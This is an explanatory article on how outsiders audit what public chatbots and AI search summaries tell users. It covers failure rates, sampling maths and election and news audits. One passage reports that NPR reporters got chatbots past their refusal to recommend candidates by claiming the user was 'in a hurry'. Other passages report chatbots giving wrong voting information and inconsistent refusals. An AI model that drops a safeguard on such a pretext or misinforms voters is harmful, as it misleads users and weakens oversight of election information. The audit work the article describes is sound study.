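# Public AI systems as semi-public resources: how outsiders can examine what they say

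## What makes a public AI system "semi-public"?

A public AI system is a computer program that answers questions or produces text and images on request, and that a company has made available to almost anyone with an internet connection. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known kind. Another kind writes the short answers that Google now places above its search results, which are the only place some people encounter the technology. Hundreds of millions of people ask these systems questions every week, on subjects including spelling, recipes, vaccines, taxes and candidates for office. Normally, only the person asking and the company can see the response.

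### From prompt to answer

Suppose somebody types "Am I eligible to vote in my state's primary election?" The example comes from *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The question, called the prompt, eventually reaches the model, the trained network that produces text or images. Engineers train a language model on an enormous body of writing until it is good at predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). To answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

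The software usually picks each word at random from likely candidates, favoring the more likely ones. This is called random sampling, and it means the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers.

The voter always uses the model as part of a system that also includes hidden instructions, filters, search, memory and a user interface. The company begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from users, on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. Filters check both the question and the answer, and may produce a refusal, in which the system declines all or part of the request. A search tool may fetch web pages and add their text to the prompt. This often helps with facts, but errors in the pages can carry over into the answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, the summary feature in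 Google Search, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

Answers can also depend on who is asking, because some systems personalise them using memory, location, settings or past chats. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024, and most of its competitors followed. Metaxa and Engler write that such features can store details such as a user's name, job, location and preferences, and sometimes files from the user's computer.

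Ordinary users reach all this through the interface, which is the website or app. Developers and researchers often use the API instead, which lets them send prompts to a model by code. The API leaves out much of what surrounds the model in the app, so an answer collected that way may differ from the one a voter sees on a phone. A phone may also run a different model, because models small enough to work on the device itself, such as Google's Gemini Nano, are less capable than those in a data centre. "What ChatGPT says about primaries" therefore refers to a range of possible answers, of which each user gets one.

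### A working definition

"Semi-public" is a working description of public AI systems, not a settled term in law or scholarship. It fits a service that a private company runs and nearly everyone can use, and whose answers usually reach one reader and leave no public record. Older media have some of these traits but combine them differently.

| | Who can open it | Does everyone see the same thing? | Does a record last? | Who holds the record |
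|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia page (Wikipedia) | Anyone | Yes | Yes, with earlier versions | The host, in public view |
| Search results page | Anyone | Mostly; results vary with place and search history | The linked pages last, the list of results does not | The search company |
| Social media feed | Usually account holders | No; the platform ranks posts for each user | Posts last until someone deletes them; the order in which a user saw them does not | The platform |
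| Private chatbot answer | Anyone can ask; only the asker sees the answer | No | In the chat history, if the user has logged in | The company, and the user while the account lasts |
| AI search summary | Anyone who searches | Not necessarily | Not for the reader; it goes when the page closes | The search company |
| Chatbot's public reply on a social network | Anyone who can view the thread | Yes | Until someone deletes it | The platform, and anyone who made a copy |

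When a Wikipedia article gives the wrong date for a primary, any reader can correct it, and the page history preserves both the error and the correction. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong date, the voter may never find out, and the next person to ask may get the right one. Users can take screenshots or share a conversation, but this preserves only what somebody found striking enough to save. Grok, in the last row of the table, is the exception among AI systems because it answers posts publicly on the social network X.

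### Shared material, private control

Much of the writing about AI as a shared resource starts with what goes into the models. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) describe the digital commons as the online material that many people build and use together (wikis, openly licensed images, public software, discussion forums), along with the infrastructure underneath it. Language models are trained on this material, and Reddit users helped select some of it, since OpenAI drew on their votes when choosing training data for its GPT models. Huang and Siddarth treat the finished model as a kind of interface to the knowledge in its training data. They add that a small team generally decides the interface's content filters, with little participation from anyone else.

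Their argument borrows from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on common-pool resources, goods such as fisheries that are hard to fence off and that each user depletes a little. The comparison is imperfect because reading an encyclopedia article doesn't use up the article, though it does use server capacity. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, that automated crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

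The same paper reports that six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, had fallen by 25% relative to similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. The comparison makes a general loss of interest in forums an unlikely explanation. This finding matters more to anyone who wants to examine answers, because a chatbot conversation doesn't leave a thread that strangers can find, dispute and correct, as a Stack Overflow question did. Noroozian and colleagues note that AI can also benefit the commons, for instance by translating open collections or improving their catalogues, but they worry that people will stop adding to it as closed chatbots meet more of their needs.

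Separate work examines whether an AI system could be a digital public good, a term formally defined as open-source software, data, standards or content that meets certain safeguards and advances the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies these goods, had not recognised any AI systems when the United Nations University published *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In a foreword to the report, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, distinguishes "open", which describes a system's licence, from "public good", which describes who benefits from it. People who lack the computers, data and expertise to run an openly licensed model may still be unable to use it. In its own foreword, the Asian Development Bank cautions against demanding total openness, because releasing every component could make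 misuse easier.

Neither idea determines whether outsiders can see a system's answers. If a clinic ran an openly licensed model for its patients, their conversations would be as private as those on ChatGPT. An outsider could download the same model and question it, but without the clinic's system prompt, filters and search tool, she would be testing a different system.

Commercial chatbots provide some of the same services as a reference library or an election office's helpline, but companies set the terms, including political ones. Metaxa and Engler recount that Google at first restricted what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and has more recently had it present both sides of political questions. Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI for "objectivity". Each of these is a defensible editorial policy, and a newspaper would have one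 too, but outsiders can't see the results of a chatbot's policy as easily as they can by buying a newspaper.

### How many people, and for what

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 900 million CTV News reported for late February. The number of people is probably smaller. OpenAI counts logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, according to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Someone who has two accounts, or who has no account and uses both a phone and a laptop, can be counted twice. There is no reliable public estimate of the number of duplicates.

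Surveys avoid that problem, but their samples may not be representative. In the United States, 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of more than 5,000 people reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Searching for information is the most common reason employed adults use them. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 92.7% of respondents said they had used a language model at least once, a figure so high that the respondents were probably more comfortable online than the average Briton. Its data on frequency may be more useful. Of those who had tried a language model, about a quarter used one daily and another third several times a week.

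News is a small part of this. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main news source. The figures come from the institute's annual Digital News Report. According to the University of Oxford, almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered the report's online survey.

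Around four in ten Americans get news from AI at least occasionally, and fewer than one in ten rely on it. Most of the difference between polls comes from how they word the question. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get the news at least occasionally. Two months later, Gallup found that only 7% relied on it "a great deal" or "a fair amount", according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). Gallup also found that 57% do not use AI for news at all, which leaves roughly 43% who do so at least a little. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 4% often get news from a chatbot, 15% sometimes and 20% rarely, for a total of 39%.

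Estimates of political use agree less closely. Metaxa and Engler report that 39% of Americans have used AI to understand politics at least rarely. This is consistent with Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, which found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics and about 24% use them to fact-check something they have seen or heard. But the newsletter Anchor Change reports a 2026 poll in which just 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. The mention of a voter's decision may have put people off, since 63% of Verasight's respondents were uncomfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate. Metaxa and Engler also report that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election.

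All these polls ask about something people remember choosing to do, but much of their exposure to AI-written text involves no choice. The Pew Research Center (2025) bought browsing data from 900 US adults for March 2025 and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary that month. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that more than half of voters planned to look for political information through Google Search and candidates' websites. Many of them will have read an AI summary without thinking of it as using AI. Google does switch its summaries off for some queries, especially breaking news, according to the Reuters Institute. Even so, the survey figures for chatbots are best read as a minimum for contact with AI-written political information.

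### Who wants to look

The influence of public AI systems gives people a reason to examine them, apart from how many users they reach. Metaxa and Engler describe a project that tested nineteen language models on more than 700 political issues and found that answers dense with factual claims persuaded people most. The adjustments that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But in another experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as those who used Google Search. Whether the influence is harmful depends on what the answers contain, and people differ in what they want to know about them.

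A voter who asks an AI system a question wants to know whether the answer is right for her own address and circumstances. Groups that work on voters' behalf try to check such answers in bulk. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that when ChatGPT and Google AI were asked routine questions about registration, polling places and mail voting before the 2026 midterms, their answers were incomplete and inconsistent, though accuracy was improving.

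Publishers care about how chatbots use their reporting, and they fear losing traffic. In early 2025 the BBC gave four chatbots its own news content, asked them about it, and found that 19% of the answers introduced factual errors. Across 27 markets, only 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% from search. But only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so roughly four in nine of those users usually click through, by their own account.

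People who suspect that a system serves them worse than it serves others can't see the disparity from a single conversation, because showing it requires comparing many users' answers. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which language models gave less accurate answers, refused more often and used more condescending language when the user had weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

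Journalists tend to start from an incident. For example, when a chatbot stops answering questions about a war, a reporter wants to know when that began and whether somebody at the company ordered it. Regulators need a sense of scale, and they have to establish which rules apply, including whether a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for large online platforms and search engines.

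Outsiders can measure how often a public AI system gives faulty answers, but not how many people receive them. Anyone can send a system a few hundred questions about mail-ballot deadlines and count the answers that have a stated fault. The share that do is the failure rate for that kind of question. The number of people a fault reaches also depends on the question mix, which is the share of real use that each kind of question makes up. If 10% of answers about deadlines are wrong and one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asks about them, 1.2 million people get a wrong answer that week. If one in a million asks, 120 do. An outside test can establish the 10%, but only OpenAI has the logs needed to tell whether the share of users who ask is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

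## Why is it hard to know what such a system tells people?

A failure rate that outsiders measure may hold only for the day, product and account they tested. Metaxa and Engler attribute this to AI systems being dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised, which they abbreviate as DEEP.

### Dynamic, ephemeral, embedded, personalised

A dynamic system answers the same question differently over time. Some of this variation comes from random sampling, so one changed answer means little. Metaxa and Engler suggest repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. Larger changes come from the web pages a search tool fetches and from the company, which may retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt or adjust a filter. Many updates happen without notice, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, so a model can change even when its name stays the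 same.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe two unannounced changes in OpenAI's models. They detected both with AI Watchman, a program that regularly asks several models to repeat the same Wikipedia passages. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing passages about Israel much more often. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject. Metaxa (who also worked on AI Watchman) and Engler report that the second change lasted about a week, so tests a month apart could easily have missed it. The timing suggests that OpenAI made a policy decision, but doesn't prove it.

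Most answers disappear, and nobody can ask last month's system a new question. States United was collecting Google AI's answers to voters' questions in early 2026 when the format changed. In late January the answers averaged 224.5 words, and 55.6% mentioned the state's official election website. From about 2 February, many were just nine words and a list of links. A researcher who began work after the change could not have recovered the January answers. Developers can still reach some dated versions of a model through the API, but not the filters, system prompt and web pages used with it at the time.

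A model is embedded in other software, which can alter or block the model's output. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot about the 2024 European and US elections. It often replied with a stock sentence saying that it couldn't respond to the topic. The code of Copilot's web page suggested that a separate layer, added in May 2024, was blocking the answers. This layer blocked 93% of English prompts about the European election but only 23% of Greek ones. Someone testing the underlying model through an API would have missed it.

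Outsiders can't observe all of these layers even when they test the app itself. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used accounts with identical settings and subscriptions for each company's chatbot, all on one network. They still couldn't rule out that a company was sending some requests to a different model or running an A/B test, in which some users get a different version of the product.

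Finally, answers are personalised. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and sent the questions to the same models through the API. When asked for five recommended companies, the API included Tesla in 93% of its answers, compared with only 35% of those from users' accounts. Other parts of the app may cause some of the gap. But the API's recommendations also became much more varied when the researchers gave it a short description of an imaginary user, so personalisation could plausibly explain such a gap.

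Users may not know what has shaped the answers they get. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows a case in which a user mentioned a preference for work-life balance and ChatGPT saved it to memory without being asked. Users can review and delete these memories, but they have to think to look for them.

The four properties are hard to separate in practice. States United also questioned Google AI from an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing, and all 79 answers were just lists of links. But States United collected these answers from 2 February, when Google was also changing the format for other users, so the browsing history may not have been the cause.

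### Endless questions and disputed faults

Even a system that never changed would be hard to survey, because people can ask it anything. States United's questions covered six voting topics. Asking one question on each topic for all 50 states, 25 times each, would take 7,500 prompts. Those prompts would cover only one wording, in one language, on one system, and would leave out the thousands of local jurisdictions with their own rules. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). An answer can also depend on everything the user typed earlier in the conversation, so a list of single questions covers only a small part of real use.

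People also disagree about what counts as a fault. States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in its first round of tests. It found none in the second round, which covered fewer states, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one declared candidate. The failure rate for that question was therefore either 0% or 88.9%, depending on whether an incomplete list counts as a fault.

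Researchers also disagree about refusals. Stanusch and colleagues regard blocking election questions as a safeguard, and criticize Copilot for applying it unevenly and ChatGPT for hardly applying it at all. Dai and colleagues treat refusals as gatekeeping that can limit access to information. A chatbot that declined to discuss an election could meet the first group's standard while adding to the refusals that the second group tracks.

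Companies have their own definitions of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five kinds, including one-sided coverage and refusals that OpenAI's rules for its models don't justify. The standard is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score. But someone who disagreed with OpenAI's rules would count different answers as biased.

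### Failure rates and the question mix

Suppose everyone agreed on what a fault is. The share of all answers that have one would still depend on what people ask. If q is one kind of question's share of the question mix, and f is its failure rate, then:

overall failure rate = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

A system's overall failure rate depends on how often it fails on each kind of question and how often people ask that kind. Outsiders can test for the first but not the second. For example, an invented system might give answers that fail 10% of the time on voting questions and 0.1% of the time on everything else. Outsiders could estimate both rates and still not know the overall rate, because they can't see what share of people's questions are about voting.

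| Voting questions as a share of use | Faults from voting questions | Faults from everything else | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% × 10% = 0.1% | 99% × 0.1% = 0.099% | about 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% | 99.9% × 0.1% = 0.0999% | about 0.11% |

An outside audit would find the same two failure rates, 10% and 0.1%, in both cases. But answers about voting make up half of all faulty answers in the first case and only about one in eleven in the second. A company deciding what to fix, or a regulator deciding what to worry about, would want to know which case it faced.

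Companies have started to publish some data on what people ask their AI systems. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a newsletter article, uses data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics. Its share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. The data don't separate questions about voting from other political questions.

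OpenAI's figures are coarser. The data dictionary for its first release describes a monthly sample of 100,000 ChatGPT messages, sorted into seven broad topics, with random noise added to protect privacy. A question about a polling place would probably fall under "seeking information", together with recipes and shopping. OpenAI has since added country-by-country data in *From asking to doing* (2026), and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to September 2026. These releases describe how people use ChatGPT but don't measure how often its answers are wrong.

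The mix of requests also changes over time. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. At 6 p.m., recipe requests reach 2.3 times their average rate. The overall failure rate can therefore rise or fall within a day even if the system doesn't change.

A company can measure the overall rate by grading a sample of real answers. OpenAI did this for political bias and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of it. It attributed the low rate to both the rarity of politically slanted questions and the model's robustness, but didn't say how much each contributed. If 0.5% of responses dealt with politics, as on Claude, up to 2% of those could be biased. If only 0.05% did, up to 20% could be. So the published figure fits either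 a very good record on political questions or a rather poor one.

Outsiders who try to calculate the total number of wrong answers have to guess a figure they don't have. Working for the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches and found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct with Google's newer model, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google said the study had "serious holes". An article in the Miami Herald estimated that there were tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, given Google's 5 trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, so the estimate seems to assume that every search produces an AI Overview, which is not the case. It also assumes that Oumi's searches resemble the ones people make, which only Google could check.

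Estimates of what people ask are also uncertain. Evertune, an AI-marketing company, estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 political prompts a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. But ChatGPT users alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If even one in a thousand of those messages concerned politics, the weekly total would be 17.5 million, about 27 times Evertune's estimate.

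### How many tests a rare fault takes

Some faults are so rare that an ordinary audit would probably miss them, yet common enough to reach many people. If a fault appears in a share p of answers, the chance that n independent answers are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in one of every 10,000 answers, 10,000 tests give a 63% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 tests.

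If a system gives a billion answers a day, a fault that appears in one of every 10,000 answers would occur 100,000 times a day. Testers work far more slowly. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested chatbots through their websites, they limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, to respect the companies' limits and avoid setting off bot detection. At that rate, at most 1,200 a day, 30,000 tests would take 25 days. By then users would have received the faulty answer 2.5 million times, and the company might have changed the system. Testers could work faster by using more accounts, if the company allowed it, or by using the API for faults that don't depend on the app.

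Seeing the fault once in 30,000 tests also leaves its true rate very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a million to one in 5,000.

Testers need far fewer tests if they know where to look. Suppose a fault occurs in one in 10,000 answers overall, but only in answers to one kind of question, which makes up 1% of use. One in 100 answers to that kind of question then has the fault, and about 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding it. Testers can use other AI models to search for such weak spots, but they may find them sooner through users' complaints and the company's logs.

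### What is new since search engines and social media

Most of these difficulties are older than chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites work from 2014 on how unstable algorithms make social media harder to audit. Search engines and social feeds also personalised what they showed, and people could type anything into a search box. The basic method predates chatbots too. Stanusch and colleagues adapted theirs from research that sent chosen queries to search engines and studied which sources ranked highest.

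Dai and colleagues point out that most audits of those earlier systems were done only once, although repeating them was useful. Follow-up tests of facial recognition helped companies reduce their error rates for people with darker skin, and successive inquiries into Facebook's housing advertisements found repeated violations of anti-discrimination law.

Ephemerality and personalisation are bigger problems with AI systems than with search engines or social media. When a list of search results disappears, the pages it linked to usually remain, but a chatbot's answer may exist nowhere else. Personalisation used to affect mainly which existing pages or posts a person saw and in what order, but now it can also change the wording and the facts. Chatbots' answers are also randomly sampled, so the same question can produce different answers, which is much less of a problem with search results.

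The largest change is in what outsiders can learn about exposure, meaning how many people saw something. Social media companies also kept much of this information private. According to Free Systems, the figure that political content made up about 6% of what Facebook users saw came from the company's executives. But many posts were public, so researchers could follow some of their spread. Google Trends shows how search interest in a phrase rises and falls. Free Systems used it to show that searches for "primary election" were already rising in April in the states that voted in May, but couldn't run the same check on Claude conversations.

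Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, said that generative AI left outsiders "completely in the dark" by comparison. They asked, for example, how many people had used chatbots to diagnose an illness and how often the answers were wrong. Usage data published since then have begun to show how many people use chatbots for such purposes, but seldom show how often the answers are wrong.

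### Why not just ask the chatbot?

Chatbots are in one respect easier to examine than social feeds, because anyone can ask ChatGPT about mail ballots and read the answer, while a stranger's Facebook feed is closed to outsiders. For some purposes a single answer is enough, since it can prove that a system is capable of a fault. For example, people could see without statistics that Google's summary about bees powering computers was wrong.

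A single good answer proves little about what a system usually tells people. If 10% of answers to a question are wrong, someone who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing no error. Asking 20 times cuts the chance of seeing no error to 12%, but the answers still come from one account over one short period. Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot thoroughly, and when they returned three months later, the share of English prompts about the European election that it blocked had fallen from 90% to 30%. They say they found the change by chance.

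Asking a chatbot about its own behaviour is even less reliable. When States United asked Google AI why its election answers had turned into lists of links, the reply mentioned improving accuracy, reducing made-up content and making AI search easier to monetise. States United found the last reason notable, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of the decision, so the reply is not good evidence of Google's reasons.

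## What can prepared test questions show?

Testers can measure how common a fault is by putting a prepared list of questions to the system under fixed conditions and grading the answers by written rules. The result is a failure rate for those questions. Audits of election and news answers have produced rates from 0% to 90%, and much of that range comes from how the testers designed the audits.

### From questions to a failure rate

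Testers have to decide what to ask. In June 2026 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to cap the country's population at 10 million, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich studied how AI summaries on Google and Bing had covered it. Hertweck explains how the team chose its searches in *Restricted (Over)view*. It started with the proposal's official name and added the names each camp preferred ("sustainability initiative" for supporters, "chaos initiative" for opponents). It then attached endings such as "summary", "pro", "con" and "how to vote?", which produced 456 queries in five languages. Because the list included more of the opponents' names for the proposal than the supporters', the team dropped one group of names from its analysis. The team was able to check the names against Google Trends before adding the endings, but testers of chatbots mostly have to guess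 how people word their questions.

Testers also need to know the right answers. They can check voting deadlines against what election offices publish, but no office publishes the correct party for a given voter. The civil liberties group Liberties tested ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's election campaign for *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). To give each question a known answer, it wrote sets of beliefs that matched the positions of particular parties. It then asked the systems for voting advice or for a percentage match with each party. Neither system gave reliable guidance.

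Testers then keep everything else the same. Stanusch and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation in a private browser window for each prompt, without logging in if the chatbot allows it, so that earlier chats can't affect the answer. They used a Dutch internet address wherever they could. They translated their prompts with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results. The Swiss team used Claude to translate its Romansh queries and had no native speaker to check them, so an odd result in Romansh could come from the translation.

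Problems in collecting the answers can be mistaken for findings. In the first days of the Swiss study, Bing showed AI summaries for around 80% of queries. Within days the figure fell to almost nothing, and some searches returned unrelated pages in Chinese or Arabic. Hertweck suspects that Microsoft had detected the automated queries. If the team had started a week later, it might have concluded that Bing rarely shows AI summaries. Google's page layout also changed several times, and the team's software stopped finding the sources that the summaries cited. The team could recover those sources only because it had saved every results page in full.

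Testers repeat each prompt because random sampling can change the answer. To find a cause, they also change only one word at a time. If, over several repeats, a chatbot blocks "When is the US election?" but answers "When is the EU election?", the place name is the likely trigger.

Some answers are easy to grade. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 event at Columbia University where election officials and other experts tested AI models. Meta's Llama 2 told them that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States. Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue". The report classes this answer as misleading because several official reviews had upheld the result, but a grader with a less strict rule might have accepted it.

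When two people grade the same material, their disagreements show how much the results depend on such judgements. In the Swiss study, at least two people labelled each of 178 web pages by topic and by position on the proposal. They disagreed about 47 pages, roughly one in four, and the lead investigator settled those cases. The team considered this good agreement, but a difference of a few percentage points between two search engines could disappear with different graders.

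Finally, testers should report how far chance could have moved the result. For n independent answers, of which a share p have the fault, the usual 95% margin is:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 10% of 400 answers had some fault, the true rate would probably lie between about 7% and 13%.

This formula is too optimistic when testers repeat a few questions many times, because a system that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If testers ask each question m times, and r measures how closely the repeats agree (from 0 to 1), the answers are worth only this many independent ones:

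effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose 20 questions are asked 20 times each, giving 400 answers, and the correlation between answers to the same question (r) is 0.5. Those 400 answers give about as much information as 38 independent ones, so if the measured rate is 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. Adding new questions usually narrows that range more than repeating the same ones.

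### Blocked answers in 2024

The audit by Stanusch and colleagues combines these steps. It grew out of work with the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur*. In spring 2024 testers asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT to plan campaigns for Dutch parties in the European election, including ways to discourage people from voting. Copilot produced propaganda, and Microsoft promised safeguards. The researchers then measured how consistently chatbots blocked questions about elections.

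The audit distinguishes two ways a company can restrict answers. In active moderation, a separate layer blocks them, as in Microsoft's Copilot. In passive moderation, the company retrains the model to answer differently. The audit's example of passive moderation is Gemini's early image generator, which Google had adjusted to show diverse people and which drew a Black woman when asked for a pope. The audit measured only blocking, which was easy to grade because a stock message is either there or not, so its results leave out any caution the companies had trained into the models.

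To test Copilot, the researchers wrote 50 questions a citizen might ask about the 2024 European election and 50 about that year's US presidential election. Twenty prompts in each set matched twenty in the other, except for the name of the election or a similar detail. Translation brought the total to 1,000 prompts in ten languages, and software sent each one twice. The researchers tested Gemini and ChatGPT with only ten prompts per election in five languages, typed in by hand.

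| System | Election | Language | Share of prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | European | English | 93% |
| Copilot | European | Greek | 23% |
| Copilot | US | English | 96% |
| Copilot | US | German | 20% |
| Gemini | Both | Five languages together | 98% |
| ChatGPT | Both | Five languages together | Very few |

Each Copilot figure in the table rests on 100 queries, so chance can't explain gaps of 70 points. The number of speakers doesn't explain them well either, because Copilot blocked fewer queries in German than in Polish, though German has more speakers. The researchers suggest a shortage of data in some languages, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft, but their results can't show which.

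The word-swap test used ten prompts in five languages, with only the keywords changed. Copilot blocked 91% of the versions with US keywords and 71.8% of those with EU keywords. In Dutch the figures were 74% and 39%, so Dutch speakers were more likely to get an answer about the election they could vote in. The 20 matched prompts from the larger test showed the same pattern for Dutch, with 45% (18 of 40 queries) and 25% (10 of 40) blocked, but chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. Across all ten languages, the matched prompts showed a difference of only 2 points.

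Blocking prevented wrong answers as well as correct ones. One answer from ChatGPT, which blocked very little, was that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, though Belgium does. Stanusch and colleagues therefore preferred Gemini's approach of blocking nearly everything, at least until the companies had a better solution.

These figures are now out of date. Copilot's blocking rate later dropped to roughly 30%, with declines in all four languages the researchers retested, so it had become more consistent by blocking less. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were all becoming more willing to answer questions about the US midterms. Once chatbots answer, testers learn little from counting stock messages and have to check the facts in the answers.

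### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

The broadest of the midterm audits covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results the day before the election, in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, who might, for instance, have missed a deadline or gone to vote on the wrong day.

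The rate varied greatly by product. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's report, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude's errors included registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. If each product answered the same number of questions, the average for the other five would be about 8%. The 13.9% figure therefore depends heavily on which products the testers included, and it isn't weighted by how many people use each one.

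Anthropic objected that part of the research had used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Meta had made a stronger version of this objection in 2024, when it called Proof News' API-based test "meaningless". The objection is reasonable in principle, and a published comparison would answer it better than an internal one.

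NPR also ran its own test of whether chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. Its reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York, and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI about state races. All five declined at first, but the reporters got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative, though none gave a list to the independent.

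OpenAI said that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists had followed the criteria in the prompts, and that it had since updated Claude's instructions. It added that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of sampled US Claude conversations from late September.

NPR was testing whether a refusal holds up, and one plausible remark that defeats it shows that it doesn't. Three invented voters can't show how often this happens, so both companies have a fair point about frequency. Anthropic's 0.01% counts requests for voting advice, not questions about deadlines and registration, so it has no bearing on the 13.9%.

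States United found error rates of at most 8.2% for ChatGPT and Google AI, which look much better than October's results. But CyberScoop reports that the study's most important measure of an answer's usefulness was whether it sent voters to their state's official election website, and answers did so less than 40% of the time. Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, told CyberScoop that an answer might name the Republican and the Democrat but omit third-party candidates, leaving the voter to think that only two people were running.

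### News answers and repeated falsehoods

Public broadcasters have run some of the largest audits of AI answers about the news. The BBC ran a test in early 2025, then worked with the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, on a wider one, with results published that October. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They checked whether each answer was accurate, credited its sources properly, separated fact from opinion and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

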